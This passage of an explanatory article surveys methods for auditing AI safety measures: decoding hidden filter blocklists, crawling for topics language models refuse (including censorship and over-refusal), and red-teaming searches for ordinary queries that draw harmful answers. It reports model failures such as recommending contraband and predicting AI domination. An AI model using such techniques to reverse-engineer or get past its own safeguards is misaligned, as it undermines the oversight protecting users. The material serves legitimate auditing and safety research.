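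An exact match is also more convincing for an embedding than for a hash. Each hash in Copilot's list is one 32-bit number, so unrelated strings can easily share it, but two unrelated phrases are extremely unlikely to agree on all 768 numbers of a CLIP vector.

A search can also reveal an entry's subject without finding its exact wording. The researchers' guesses for the three remaining entries had similarities of 0.93 to 0.95, close enough to show that these entries covered the same subjects as the rest. Such guesses can still miss details that matter to anyone checking what the filter was meant to catch. One named the right kind of image but missed that the hidden phrase referred specifically to children.

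A searcher can hash 100 million phrases far more quickly than run them through CLIP, but neither encoding offers much protection for a short list of common words. Rando and colleagues point out that even a cryptographic hash, which is designed to be impossible to reverse, wouldn't have hidden the concepts, because there are so few plausible ones to try. Picking one word from a list of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, compared with about 79 for a password of 12 random keyboard characters.

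A longer hash would have made Copilot's list easier to decode, since it would have removed the false matches. Adding a salt to each entry would have increased the calculations needed to test 10,000 words from 10,000 to 11.7 million, which is still very little work for a modern computer. An operator that wants to hide a list of ordinary words therefore has to limit who can test guesses and how fast, for instance by keeping the list on a server.

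### What the image filter blocked and missed

All 17 of the main concepts concerned nudity or sex, and none concerned violence, gore or other disturbing material. This explained why the filter had let through violent images, including some of children, in the researchers' earlier tests. The three vectors for children only lower the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, so they add no protection against violence.

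Testing alone would have suggested this gap, but it couldn't have ruled out that the filter caught other kinds of violence. The list showed that the developers hadn't included violence at all. An application developer could conclude that adjusting the thresholds wouldn't help and that the product needed a separate check for violent images.

The list was much less useful for predicting which harmless images the filter would block. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, it blocked none. The Trump pictures were close to a general label for unsafe content in CLIP's representation, although nothing on the decoded list referred to politicians.

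With only fifteen pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to more than three quarters. The comparison with the other people is stronger evidence, because it points to Trump's name and appearance rather than the swimsuit. The researchers came across the example by chance and didn't try to measure how common such errors were.

The filter made similar mistakes for other users. It blocked a picture of dolphins that Boykis was making for a blog post, and an artist found that it matched some abstract images to nudity and to one of the vectors for children. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) decided against using the filter to measure inappropriate images because it flagged too many harmless ones.

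Decoding therefore reveals more about Copilot's filter than about the image filter. Copilot's filter looked for exact hashes, so someone who knew all 1,170 terms could predict almost everything it would block. The image filter blocks whatever CLIP places near 17 phrases. A searcher who knows the phrases can tell what the developers meant to block, but has to run images through the filter to learn what it catches. Rando and colleagues published an online tool that does this for any image and shows the concepts it matches.

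### Should developers hide the list?

Rando and colleagues argue that developers should document their safety measures openly. They appeal to a principle from cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883), that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. If outsiders can study a filter, they can find its faults and help fix them.

The researchers argued that the lack of documentation could mislead companies and hobbyists who build products on a public model. Someone making a drawing app for children might reasonably assume that a "safety filter" blocks gore. They had no easy way to find out that it didn't, and so no reason to add another check. The researchers also worried that developers could use the same technique for censorship. A stored vector looks like any other list of numbers, so users can't see whether it stands for pornography or a political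 slogan. Copilot's list includes ordinary political words among the slurs, which suggests that the worry is realistic, although nothing shows that GitHub meant to suppress political views.

When Rando and colleagues shared their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this as a valid point but thought the disadvantages of hiding them were greater.

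A contributor called natolambert gave the other reason in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, which proposed text for the model's documentation. The text describes the concepts as intentionally hidden to make reverse-engineering of the filter less likely. The developers seem to have adopted this sentence, since it also appears in the copy of the documentation on DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page.

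The filter's developers could spare users from reading explicit words without keeping the list secret. They could put it behind a warning or publish only the subjects it covers. For example, one sentence saying that the filter looked for sexual content and not violence would have told app developers the most important thing.

The encoding provided very little of the secrecy needed to prevent reverse-engineering. The researchers decoded most of the list within two months of the model's release, using a minute of computing time. They also found ways past the filter that didn't require knowing the concepts, so hiding the words had not prevented misuse.

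Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to have a secret key, but this is a weak defense for concealing the blocklists of these two products. The lists consist of common words, which are easier to guess than a random key. Unlike replacing a leaked key, replacing the words would also change what the filter blocks.

The case for concealment is stronger for a list like Copilot's. An exact-match filter blocks only the terms on its list, so knowing them helps people avoid it. Publishing 1,170 terms, many of them slurs, would also expose more people to offensive language than publishing 17 phrases. But GitHub could have told programmers that Copilot stops at certain words and given them a way to report mistakes without revealing the list.

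The blocklist used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, was public, so outsiders could study its effects without decoding it. C4's creators removed every page that contained a word from this list of offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared the filtered collection with a version that had skipped this step. The researchers could then sort the removed pages by topic and examine whether the filter was more likely to remove text that mentioned minorities or used dialects associated with them. They needed the removed pages as well as the list to do this.

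Later work on image filters also used the decoded concepts. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a new safety checker for image generators, cites the reverse-engineering when discussing the old filter's weaknesses and describes that filter as still the only open-source one made for this kind of model. The developers' own documentation had improved much less. CompVis, the research group that shares the filter, had no *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* when Rando and colleagues wrote their paper. The later version lists none of the concepts and contains only the words "More information needed" under most of its headings, including the one for test results.

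## Listing the topics a language model refuses

People could decode the blocklists of Copilot and Stable Diffusion because the products contained them. A language model that has learned to refuse contains no such list. It can also refuse topics that weren't in its training examples, so even its developers may not know everything it refuses.

Auditors often write their own list of topics to test. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, asked the model to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. This method can't find a refused topic that the auditors left off the list. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) proposed a search that starts without a list. They define this task, refusal discovery, as finding the full set of topics that a language model refuses to discuss.

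### How the crawler works

The program resembles a web crawler, which follows the links on one page to find more pages. Its list starts with a single generic phrase about sensitive subjects. In each round, the program picks a random entry, called the seed, from the list and gets the model to name related subjects that the model avoids. This step relies on an interface that lets the caller write the start of the model's reply. The program keeps only the first ten terms in the reply because longer lists tend to be repetitive.

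Next, the program removes duplicates. It translates Chinese terms into English, cleans up the text and computes an embedding of each term. If a new term is too similar to one it already has, the program drops it.

The program then tests whether the model refuses each remaining term. It has the model write six requests for help with the subject, then sends those requests back to the model. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the program counts the term as refused and adds it to the list, where it can become a seed in a later round. Testing ten new terms therefore takes 60 requests, plus the calls needed to write them.

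An earlier version of the test asked the model for its opinion of each term. That worked for subjects such as fraud, but it missed refusals that depend on how a user asks. For example, a model may discuss the topic of incomplete requests but still decline a request that lacks necessary information. Having the model write realistic requests solved this problem.

Six requests are a small sample. Suppose the model refuses each request about a subject with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the six end in refusal is then:

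| Refusal rate for the subject | Chance that the crawler lists it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 98% |

The test is reliable for subjects that the model nearly always refuses, but a crawl through hundreds of terms will also list some that the model usually answers. Small samples can be misleading. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) measured how much more often models censored questions about China than matching questions about Western countries. For the model Kimi-K2, the gap was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind and 9 points with 32.

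The result also depends on which six requests the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of single words similarly depend on the questions used to test them. They ranked their vocabulary twice, adding each word first to harmless questions that a model tended to refuse and then to harmless questions that it almost never refused. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

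### Why no single similarity threshold worked

Rager and colleagues labelled 154 pairs of terms by hand as duplicate or distinct to find how similar two terms' embeddings must be for the terms to count as duplicates. No single similarity threshold separated the two groups well. Embeddings reflect how general a phrase is as well as its subject, so two broad phrases on different subjects can be closer together than a broad phrase and a specific example of it.

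Suppose the list already contains "computer crime" and the crawler finds two new terms. "Financial crime" is a different topic, but its similarity to "computer crime" is 0.70 because both are short, general phrases about crime. "Breaking into a hospital's network" belongs under computer crime but scores only 0.55 (both scores are invented). A threshold of 0.50 removes both terms, and 0.75 keeps both. A threshold between the two scores removes the new topic and keeps the duplicate, so no threshold handles both terms correctly.

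If the threshold is too low, the crawler discards a new topic without testing it and never explores related subjects. A threshold that is too high makes the crawler use queries on repeats, but researchers can merge those afterwards. The final lists contained duplicates, so the researchers had a language model group the terms into topics.

The number of topics then depends on how finely that model divides them. The researchers asked for groups as specific as a single event, date or law, but used much broader categories when they compared models. If one model refused 40 topics and another refused 60, the difference would mean little unless the topics were grouped the same way for both.

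Translation causes further mistakes. In the crawl of Meta's Llama 3.3, the Chinese word for Trojan horse malware became "horses" in English. The embedding of "horses" is unlikely to be near those of other hacking terms. The DeepSeek list also includes some entries that aren't topics, such as a stock apology for being unable to answer, which the crawler recorded as a forbidden subject.

### Checking the crawler against a known list

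Rager and colleagues measured recall on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers had published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics in ten categories. Some topics involve harm, such as hate speech and fraud, and others are requests the model can't sensibly fulfil, such as describing its dreams.

With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler reached a recall of 0.83. Asking the model directly what it refuses reached 0.77 with fewer prompts. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 topics, but the results for the ten categories add up to 30. The correct count is probably 30, since 30 out of 36 is 0.83, while 31 would be 0.86, and the paper names six topics that the crawler missed.

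Asking the model directly found 28 topics. The crawler found those and two more, which were subjective questions and requests for kinds of output that the model can't produce. Both methods found every topic in the categories about harm. Four of the six topics that both missed involved treating the model as a person, for instance by asking it to share a challenge it had faced.

These figures measure how much of the topic list in the training data the crawler recovered, and that list may differ from the topics the model refuses. Training may have failed to make Tulu refuse some of the 36 topics, and may have made it refuse others that its developers never intended. Recall also doesn't count false entries, so a crawler could score well while listing many topics that the model discusses freely.

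Models can often predict their own refusals, so it isn't surprising that asking worked so well on Tulu. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) showed four models 300 requests in several wordings, asked whether they would refuse, and then sent the same requests in new conversations. The predictions were right 80% of the time for Llama 3.1 405B and 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy was only 56% to 79% for requests that a model refused some of the time.

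Llama wrongly predicted a refusal about 31% of the time for requests that it almost always answered. A crawler should therefore test the topics that a model lists as refused, since an untested list from Llama would include many that it discusses. Listing is also harder than predicting, because the model has to generate the topics instead of being shown a request.

### DeepSeek and Perplexity

Rager and colleagues then crawled four models whose training data are not public. These included Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training that Llama model to imitate its much larger R1. All four refused many requests about illegal activities, but they differed in which political topics they refused. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused to discuss subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, most of which Llama and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 discussed.

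The crawler found political topics that DeepSeek-R1-70B refuses, but asking the model directly for its forbidden topics did not reveal them. This is better evidence for the crawler than the two extra topics on Tulu, because direct questioning missed a whole category. There is no official list for DeepSeek, so the researchers could only compare their findings with published accounts of Chinese censorship. Those accounts can confirm expected topics but cannot show how many unexpected ones the crawler missed.

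DeepSeek-R1-70B is a reasoning model, which normally writes out its thinking before it answers. When it refused, it usually left this thinking section empty. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and other replies, the section was empty in 96% of refusals, but 40% of the replies with an empty section were not refusals. Some of these were short, ordinary answers, and others were longer ones that followed the Communist Party's position. An empty section is a useful clue to a refusal, but it rarely causes one by itself. When the researchers forced the section to be empty for 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea.

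The search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship, and the company found no censorship in its own tests of the result, R1-1776. The crawler found ten groups of political topics that a compressed version of the 70B model refused. The uncompressed version refused none of them. The compression, known as quantization, saved memory by storing each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the compressed model, while its tests had used the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

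This is stronger evidence for testing the version people use than for searching without a fixed list, although Rager and colleagues present it as a success for that kind of search. The compressed model refused a plain question about Tiananmen Square, which any list of politically sensitive topics would include. So Perplexity's existing tests would probably have caught the problem if the company had run them on that version.

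Other audits have found similar differences. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed markedly from those of a mostly Western set of models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on American politics. In the 646-topic audit, DeepSeek's own service sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer, which suggests a filter outside the model. Crawling a downloaded copy would miss the topics blocked by that filter.

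Models that share the name DeepSeek-R1 may refuse different topics, so a list of refusals from the smaller 70B model may not match the original's. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) chose not to study the 70B model because it gave false answers much less often than the original R1. They suspect that it inherited less censorship because it was built on Llama.

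### What a list of refusals can tell an auditor

A list of the topics a model refuses shows where users will fail to get help, so it is useful for finding censorship and needless caution. Finding inputs that produce harmful answers requires a different search, because the model answers those inputs. If a model declines to explain how to commit fraud, for example, the refusal has prevented a harmful answer.

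A topic may be missing from the list because the crawler never reached it, or because the model answers with falsehoods or propaganda. Frank asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. An automated judge also scored the answers from 1, for neutral, to 5, for complete adherence to the Party's position:

| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average score of other answers |
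|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

All three models gave heavily slanted answers, so a list of refusals would have missed most of the censorship in each. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the newest model was the least censored. The samples are small and the judge is imperfect, and two of the newest model's answers were short scripts that the judge also rated as close to refusals.

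Researchers can include such answers by defining refusal more broadly. The instructions for the automated judge in *Refusal Steering* (2025) count propaganda and the denial of well-documented events as refusals. Under that rule, the newest Qwen model would be counted as refusing almost everything on Frank's list instead of nothing. Casademunt and colleagues instead checked answers to 90 questions against more than 1,500 facts, and recorded which facts each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted. This method shows censorship much more clearly, but someone has to choose the questions and collect the facts first, so it can again miss topics that nobody thought to include.

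Partial refusals also affect the count. GPT-5.2 often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, the accuracy of that model's predictions fell from 89% to 57%, while Llama's barely changed. Refusals have also become harder to count automatically. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 unexplained refusals by the older GPT-4o were identical. Newer models give more varied explanations, so a program that looks for stock phrases will miss more of their refusals.

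The topics a model refuses can also depend on the language of the request. The Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese. The crawler writes its test requests in Chinese if the term contains Chinese characters, and in English otherwise. Since it translates terms before looking for duplicates, it may discard the Chinese version of a topic it has already tested in English. An auditor comparing the two languages would need to test every topic in both.

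A list of refused topics also doesn't show whether the developers intended a refusal, or whether it came from the model or a separate filter. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than other models, and attributed this to classifiers that Anthropic had deployed with it. An auditor needs information from the developer to tell these causes apart.

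### Refusals that the crawler can't reach

The crawler finds only topics that the model can name, and Rager and colleagues note on their project page that a model might consistently refuse a topic without being able to name it as forbidden. Researchers with white-box access can look for such topics in the model's internal activity. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to separate the internal patterns that two models share from those that only one has. Without a list of topics, they found a pattern for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two models and a mechanism for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. An auditor who finds such a pattern still has to send the model requests to learn which topics it affects.

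Closed models offer no such access, and most no longer allow the crawl either. When Rager and colleagues wrote their paper, the interfaces for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models didn't let callers write the start of the model's reply, but Anthropic's did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, doesn't support this, and neither do later models such as Claude Fable 5. Two weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped offering Claude Haiku 3.5, the only closed model in the study, on its own service, though Amazon and Google continued to offer it.

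Only the step that generates new terms needs this feature. An auditor could take terms from another source, such as a crawl of an open model or the closed model's own description of its limits, and run the same refusal test with ordinary prompts. The search would then cover only what those sources suggest, and a model's own description can leave out a lot, as with DeepSeek's political topics.

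## Searching for ordinary questions that produce harmful answers

Questions that a model answers badly don't appear on any blocklist or list of refusals, so a searcher has to ask questions and judge the answers. Bad answers are usually rare, so most random questions don't produce one. Researchers have tried to find bad answers with fewer queries by using embeddings to locate them and, more recently, by searching for whole categories of questions.

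### Two chatbots in 2022

Si, Backes and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, measured how often two openly available chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot, gave toxic replies, meaning offensive, hateful or violent ones. They used posts from 4chan's politics board and comments from four Reddit forums as queries. Google's Perspective classifier scored every query and reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic. The 4chan results were:

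| | BlenderBot-small | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, as a share of all replies | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Toxic replies to harmless queries, as a share of all replies | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| Chance that a harmless query got a toxic reply | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Chance that a toxic query got a toxic reply | 11.3% | 15.3% |

Harmless queries therefore produced 62% of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies, and a filter that blocked every toxic query would not have prevented them. (The paper's introduction describes the 5.2% and 2.7% as shares of the toxic replies, but its results table gives them as shares of all exchanges.) The Reddit comments were milder, and only 1% to 4% of the replies to them were toxic.

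The researchers then computed an embedding of each harmless 4chan query that had drawn a toxic reply from BlenderBot-small and sorted the queries into 100 clusters. The clusters with the mildest queries tended to have the most toxic replies. Some of these queries were generic questions about what somebody had meant, while other clusters centred on subjects such as the news industry or Israel.

Si and colleagues also trained a small language model, GPT-2, to imitate the harmless queries that had drawn toxic replies. About 23% of GPT-2's harmless queries drew toxic replies from TwitterBot, far more than the 3.7% for harmless 4chan posts. For BlenderBot-small the figure was 2.7%, lower than for the posts themselves, so imitating past successes is an unreliable way to search. Both chatbots are tiny by current standards, and their failure rates are weak evidence about today's models.

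### Mapping the regions where a model fails

Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues at IBM (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used embeddings to find groups of questions with similar meanings that were especially likely to produce harmful answers. They first built a set of questions called AttaQ. They took some from conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, and had a language model write others. For one part of the set, they started from 94 offences listed on Wikipedia, had the language model name the actions involved in each, and then had it write questions that someone planning those actions might ask.

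They put the questions to five open models. A preference model, trained on people's judgements of answers, scored each reply from 0 for harmful to 1 for harmless, taking the question into account. The question matters because a street address is harmless in reply to a question about a nearby restaurant but may be dangerous in reply to one about an executive's home. Scores from a separate detector of hateful, abusive and profane language were almost uncorrelated with the harm scores, so searching the replies for offensive words would have missed most of the harm.

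The two obvious ways to find weak regions can both mislead. Suppose a set contains 110 questions about locks, and the model answers 100 safely and ten harmfully. If the searcher groups questions by meaning and takes each group's median score, the locks group looks safe, even if all ten harmful answers concern one kind of lock. If the searcher instead discards the safely answered questions before grouping, the remaining ten look like a weak region, even if they are scattered among the safe ones.

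One of the researchers' solutions builds the harm score into the distance between two questions:

d(i, j) = [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)] + 0.1 × (h_i + h_j)

Here e is a question's embedding and h is the harmlessness score of its answer. Suppose two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.85. If both answers are harmful and score 0.1, the distance between the questions is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. If both are harmless and score 0.9, the distance is 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.33. Questions with harmful answers therefore stay close together and form clusters, while the others end up farther apart.

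The method that worked best keeps meaning and harm separate. It starts with every question in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, but skips any merge that would mix harmful and harmless answers too much. Kour and colleagues compared each method's five worst clusters. For MPT-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, the average harmlessness was 0.13 with this method and 0.45 with grouping by meaning alone. For Llama 2, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. The method found the most harmful clusters in four of the five models.

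The clustering has to be redone for each model, because one model's weak regions are a poor guide to another's. The correlation between two models' scores on the same questions was never above 0.26. Clustering also saves no queries, since the searcher has to ask every question first. Most AttaQ questions openly ask for help with something harmful, so the clusters mainly show where a model fails to refuse. The same technique would work on innocent questions, but someone would have to collect them.

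### Choosing the next question with a surrogate model

Embeddings can also help a searcher decide what to ask next. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian optimization, a standard method for finding high values of a function that takes a lot of time or compute to evaluate. Here, evaluating the function means sending a question to a chatbot and scoring the reply. The method fits a surrogate model, which takes little compute to run and predicts the score of an untried question from its embedding.

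Their surrogate is a Gaussian process. It gives each untried question *u* a predicted score *m* and an uncertainty *s*:

m = μ + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

s² = σ² − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

The vector *y* lists the scores of the questions tried so far. The vector *k* contains the covariance between the score of *u* and each of theirs, which is larger for questions with similar embeddings, and the matrix *K* contains the same quantity for each pair of tried questions. Before any tests, every question has the expected score μ and the variance σ². The search then picks the question with the greatest expected improvement over a reference score f*:

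EI = (m − f*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (m − f*) / s

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. A question can rank highly because the surrogate predicts a harmful reply, or because the question is unlike any tried so far and its score is very uncertain.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes insults its users. A classifier scores replies from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as offensive. In this toy model an embedding is a single number, μ is 0, σ is 0.5, and the correlation between two questions' scores halves with every unit of distance between them. The searcher has five questions and has asked two:

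| Question | Embedding | Actual score | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you think of my neighbour? | 0 | not asked | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| What do you think of my dancing? | 2 | not asked | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| What do you think of my singing? | 3 | 0.4 | | | |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 9 | −0.8 | | | |
| How long should I cook rice? | 10 | not asked | −0.40 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

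The dancing question is one unit from the singing question, so its predicted score is half of 0.4, or 0.2. The neighbour question is three units away, so its predicted score is an eighth of 0.4, or 0.05. The reference score is 0 because the searcher wants any offensive reply, not just one worse than the last. The searcher therefore asks about dancing. If the reply is polite and scores −0.2, the neighbour question's predicted score falls to −0.05 and its expected improvement falls to 0.17. That is still well above the rice question's expected improvement, so the searcher asks about the neighbour next.

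Such a search might produce many slightly different questions about singing, so Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty for questions that share many words and word pairs with earlier successes. A second version of the method also edits the chosen question. It replaces a few words with alternatives from a language model and uses another surrogate to pick the best edit.

They tested the method on BlenderBot-3B with a budget of 20,000 queries. In one experiment they removed all offensive inputs, so that only harmless-looking ones remained. The figures show how many of the queries drew an offensive reply:

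| Way of choosing queries | Inputs written by a language model | Inputs from a dialogue dataset |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Highest input-offensiveness score first | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Bayesian optimisation with edits | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The Bayesian versions in this table used each input's offensiveness score as well as its embedding. On the dialogue dataset, using the embeddings worked no better than ranking inputs by that score alone. Most of the improvement came from editing the questions, which can also make them less like what a user would type. Lee and colleagues measured how varied the successful questions were, but not how natural they were.

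The saving in queries was clearer when Lee and colleagues compared their method with ones based on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which had a language model write test questions and found tens of thousands of failures. The methods they tested needed the chatbot's answers to the entire pool of up to a million inputs before producing new questions. On the unfiltered machine-written pool, the best of these reached a success rate of 12%, while Bayesian optimisation with edits reached 39% without those extra queries.

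All these rates depend on the classifier that scores the replies. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an automated search sent Llama 2 a question about how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. The model replied that cats are not capable of friendship, and the classifier gave this a toxicity probability of 0.99. People who wrote test questions by hand for the same study never got a reply that scored above 0.5. A search for the highest scores will also find replies that the classifier has scored wrongly, so someone has to read a sample of the results.

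The search is also limited to the kinds of harm its classifier can detect. When Lee and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, they used its own safety filter to judge the images. The decoded blocklist showed that this filter covers sexual content but not violence, so the search could not identify violent images as failures.

### ARCA's joint objective

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, treated the input and the output as a pair to find together. Their method, ARCA, looks for a prompt *x* and an output *o* that solve

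maximise φ(x, o), subject to f(x) = o

The function φ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor is looking for. It could, for example, add a score for how harmless the prompt is to a score for how toxic the output is. The condition f(x) = o requires the model to produce this output when it always picks the most likely next word or word fragment.

That condition is either true or false, so it gives an optimiser no hint about whether it is getting closer. Jones and colleagues replaced it with a term that rises gradually as the output becomes more likely:

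maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the model's probability of producing *o* after *x*, and λ sets how much this probability counts. Searching for the prompt and output together helps find rare behaviour because the optimiser can improve the output directly instead of relying on a change in the prompt to produce it.

ARCA needs white-box access, and Jones and colleagues left auditing through an ordinary interface as an open problem. They tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J, and many of the prompts it found were unnatural or gibberish. Few users will ever send such a prompt, even though it proves that the model can produce the output.

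### Why a single prompt is too narrow

More recent work shows that one answer to one prompt is poor evidence of how a model behaves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful requests and had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each, none meant to trick the target model. The rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore judge a model safe on a subject where another user's wording would regularly produce harmful answers.

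Asking a question only once can also miss harmful answers. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, ten attempts will all look safe in about 90% of cases. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes sampling every prompt a few times, then using information derived from the prompts to predict which apparently safe ones deserve many more attempts. Among prompts with the same number of observed failures, this information helped predict where hidden failures would appear. The approach resembles a surrogate model, but it is used to choose which questions to repeat as well as which to ask next.

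*ProbeLLM* (2026) studies wrong answers in general. It distinguishes a failure case, which is a single input with an incorrect answer, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern with a common cause. Developers need to know the pattern because a fix for one prompt may not work when the prompt is reworded.

### Searching for categories

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for such patterns directly. They define a category as a short description in plain language that many different queries could fit, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles. They look for categories in which a model often breaks a principle it should follow, such as not being sexist or not encouraging crime.

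Their reason is the size of real deployments. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a category, and the model answers 30% of those badly. A service with ten million queries a day would give 300 bad answers daily, but a fixed test of 1,000 typical queries would have only a 10% chance of including any from that category. A method that optimises individual prompts may instead find one that always produces a bad answer but that nobody would send.

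The researchers collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, mostly records of conversations with chatbots. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each query, covering its content, style, tone and format. They used these lists to train one model to write realistic categories of queries and another to write realistic queries for a given category.

They also trained a scoring model for each of 12 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. To score a category, the method writes 16 queries, sends them to the target model and averages the scores of the answers:

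R(c) = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_16) / 16

A higher score means a worse violation. The scale has no fixed meaning and differs between principles, so a 5 for sexism can't be compared with a 5 for illegal activity.

### The two search algorithms

*Category-level reinforcement learning* (CRL) trains the model that writes categories. In each round, the model writes 16 categories, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that scored well. The model that writes the queries stays fixed so that its queries remain like those in the public data. If it were trained too, it might learn to produce strange prompts that break the target. With 16 queries per category, each round takes 256 queries, so the budget of 102,400 queries allows 400 rounds.

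*Query-category iteration* (QCI) searches for harmful answers without changing the models' weights. It keeps the five queries that have produced the worst answers so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what they have in common in five attributes. QCI then writes and tests 240 new queries: 40 from random categories, and 40 each from combinations of one, two, three, four and all five attributes. If any of the new answers are bad enough, their queries replace those of the five with the least bad answers, and the cycle starts again.

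For example, suppose the five worst answers all followed requests for a numbered list of jokes about a profession. Some new queries will ask for jokes without a list, and others for a list without jokes. If only the jokes about a profession lead to bad answers, the next description will leave out the list. Each search soon settles on one area, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 at once from different starting points and keep the best category.

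### Scores, failures and costs

They compared both algorithms with a baseline that tried random categories. All three had 102,400 queries per run, and the researchers averaged three runs. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, the best categories had these scores:

| Principle | Random | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
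| No support for illegal behaviour | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The same pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they scored on all 12 principles. Both algorithms beat random search on all 12, and CRL ended ahead of QCI on 11. QCI improved faster early in a run, so it suits short searches. Each category's score is an average over 16 queries, so picking the best average favours categories that scored well by chance. This should also inflate the random baseline's result, since it could try 6,400 categories.

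The researchers calculated these scores without excluding queries that openly asked for bad behaviour, so the scores don't measure failures on ordinary questions. In one run on GPT-4.1-Mini, CRL's best category for abuse consisted of instructions to be rude and aggressive, with profanity in Spanish.

To find more surprising failures, Rahn and colleagues added a filter model that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too directly for a violation. They report the results as examples:

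- GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended contraband, including improvised weapons, when users asked about useful items for surviving in prison.
- Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as staging accidents for the insurance money, in response to questions about unofficial but legal car businesses.
- Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when a user wanted funny names for women's courses.
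- Llama 3.1 8B frequently predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity when a user asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology.

For two categories, the researchers also measured how often a particular failure occurred. Claude Haiku 3.5 described migrants as a problem in 29% of its answers to Russian queries that asked for a set number of disadvantages of Paris from a tourist's point of view. The rate fell each time the researchers changed one attribute, such as replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. The failure therefore depended on the combination of attributes, and an auditor who tested languages and subjects separately could easily have missed it. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed to have a family and a life history in some casual Chinese essays about the Spring Festival, and it did so less often as the researchers removed attributes from that category.

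In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which they haven't tested. Developers train models on separate datasets for different purposes, and a model may learn accidental links between a format or language and a kind of answer.

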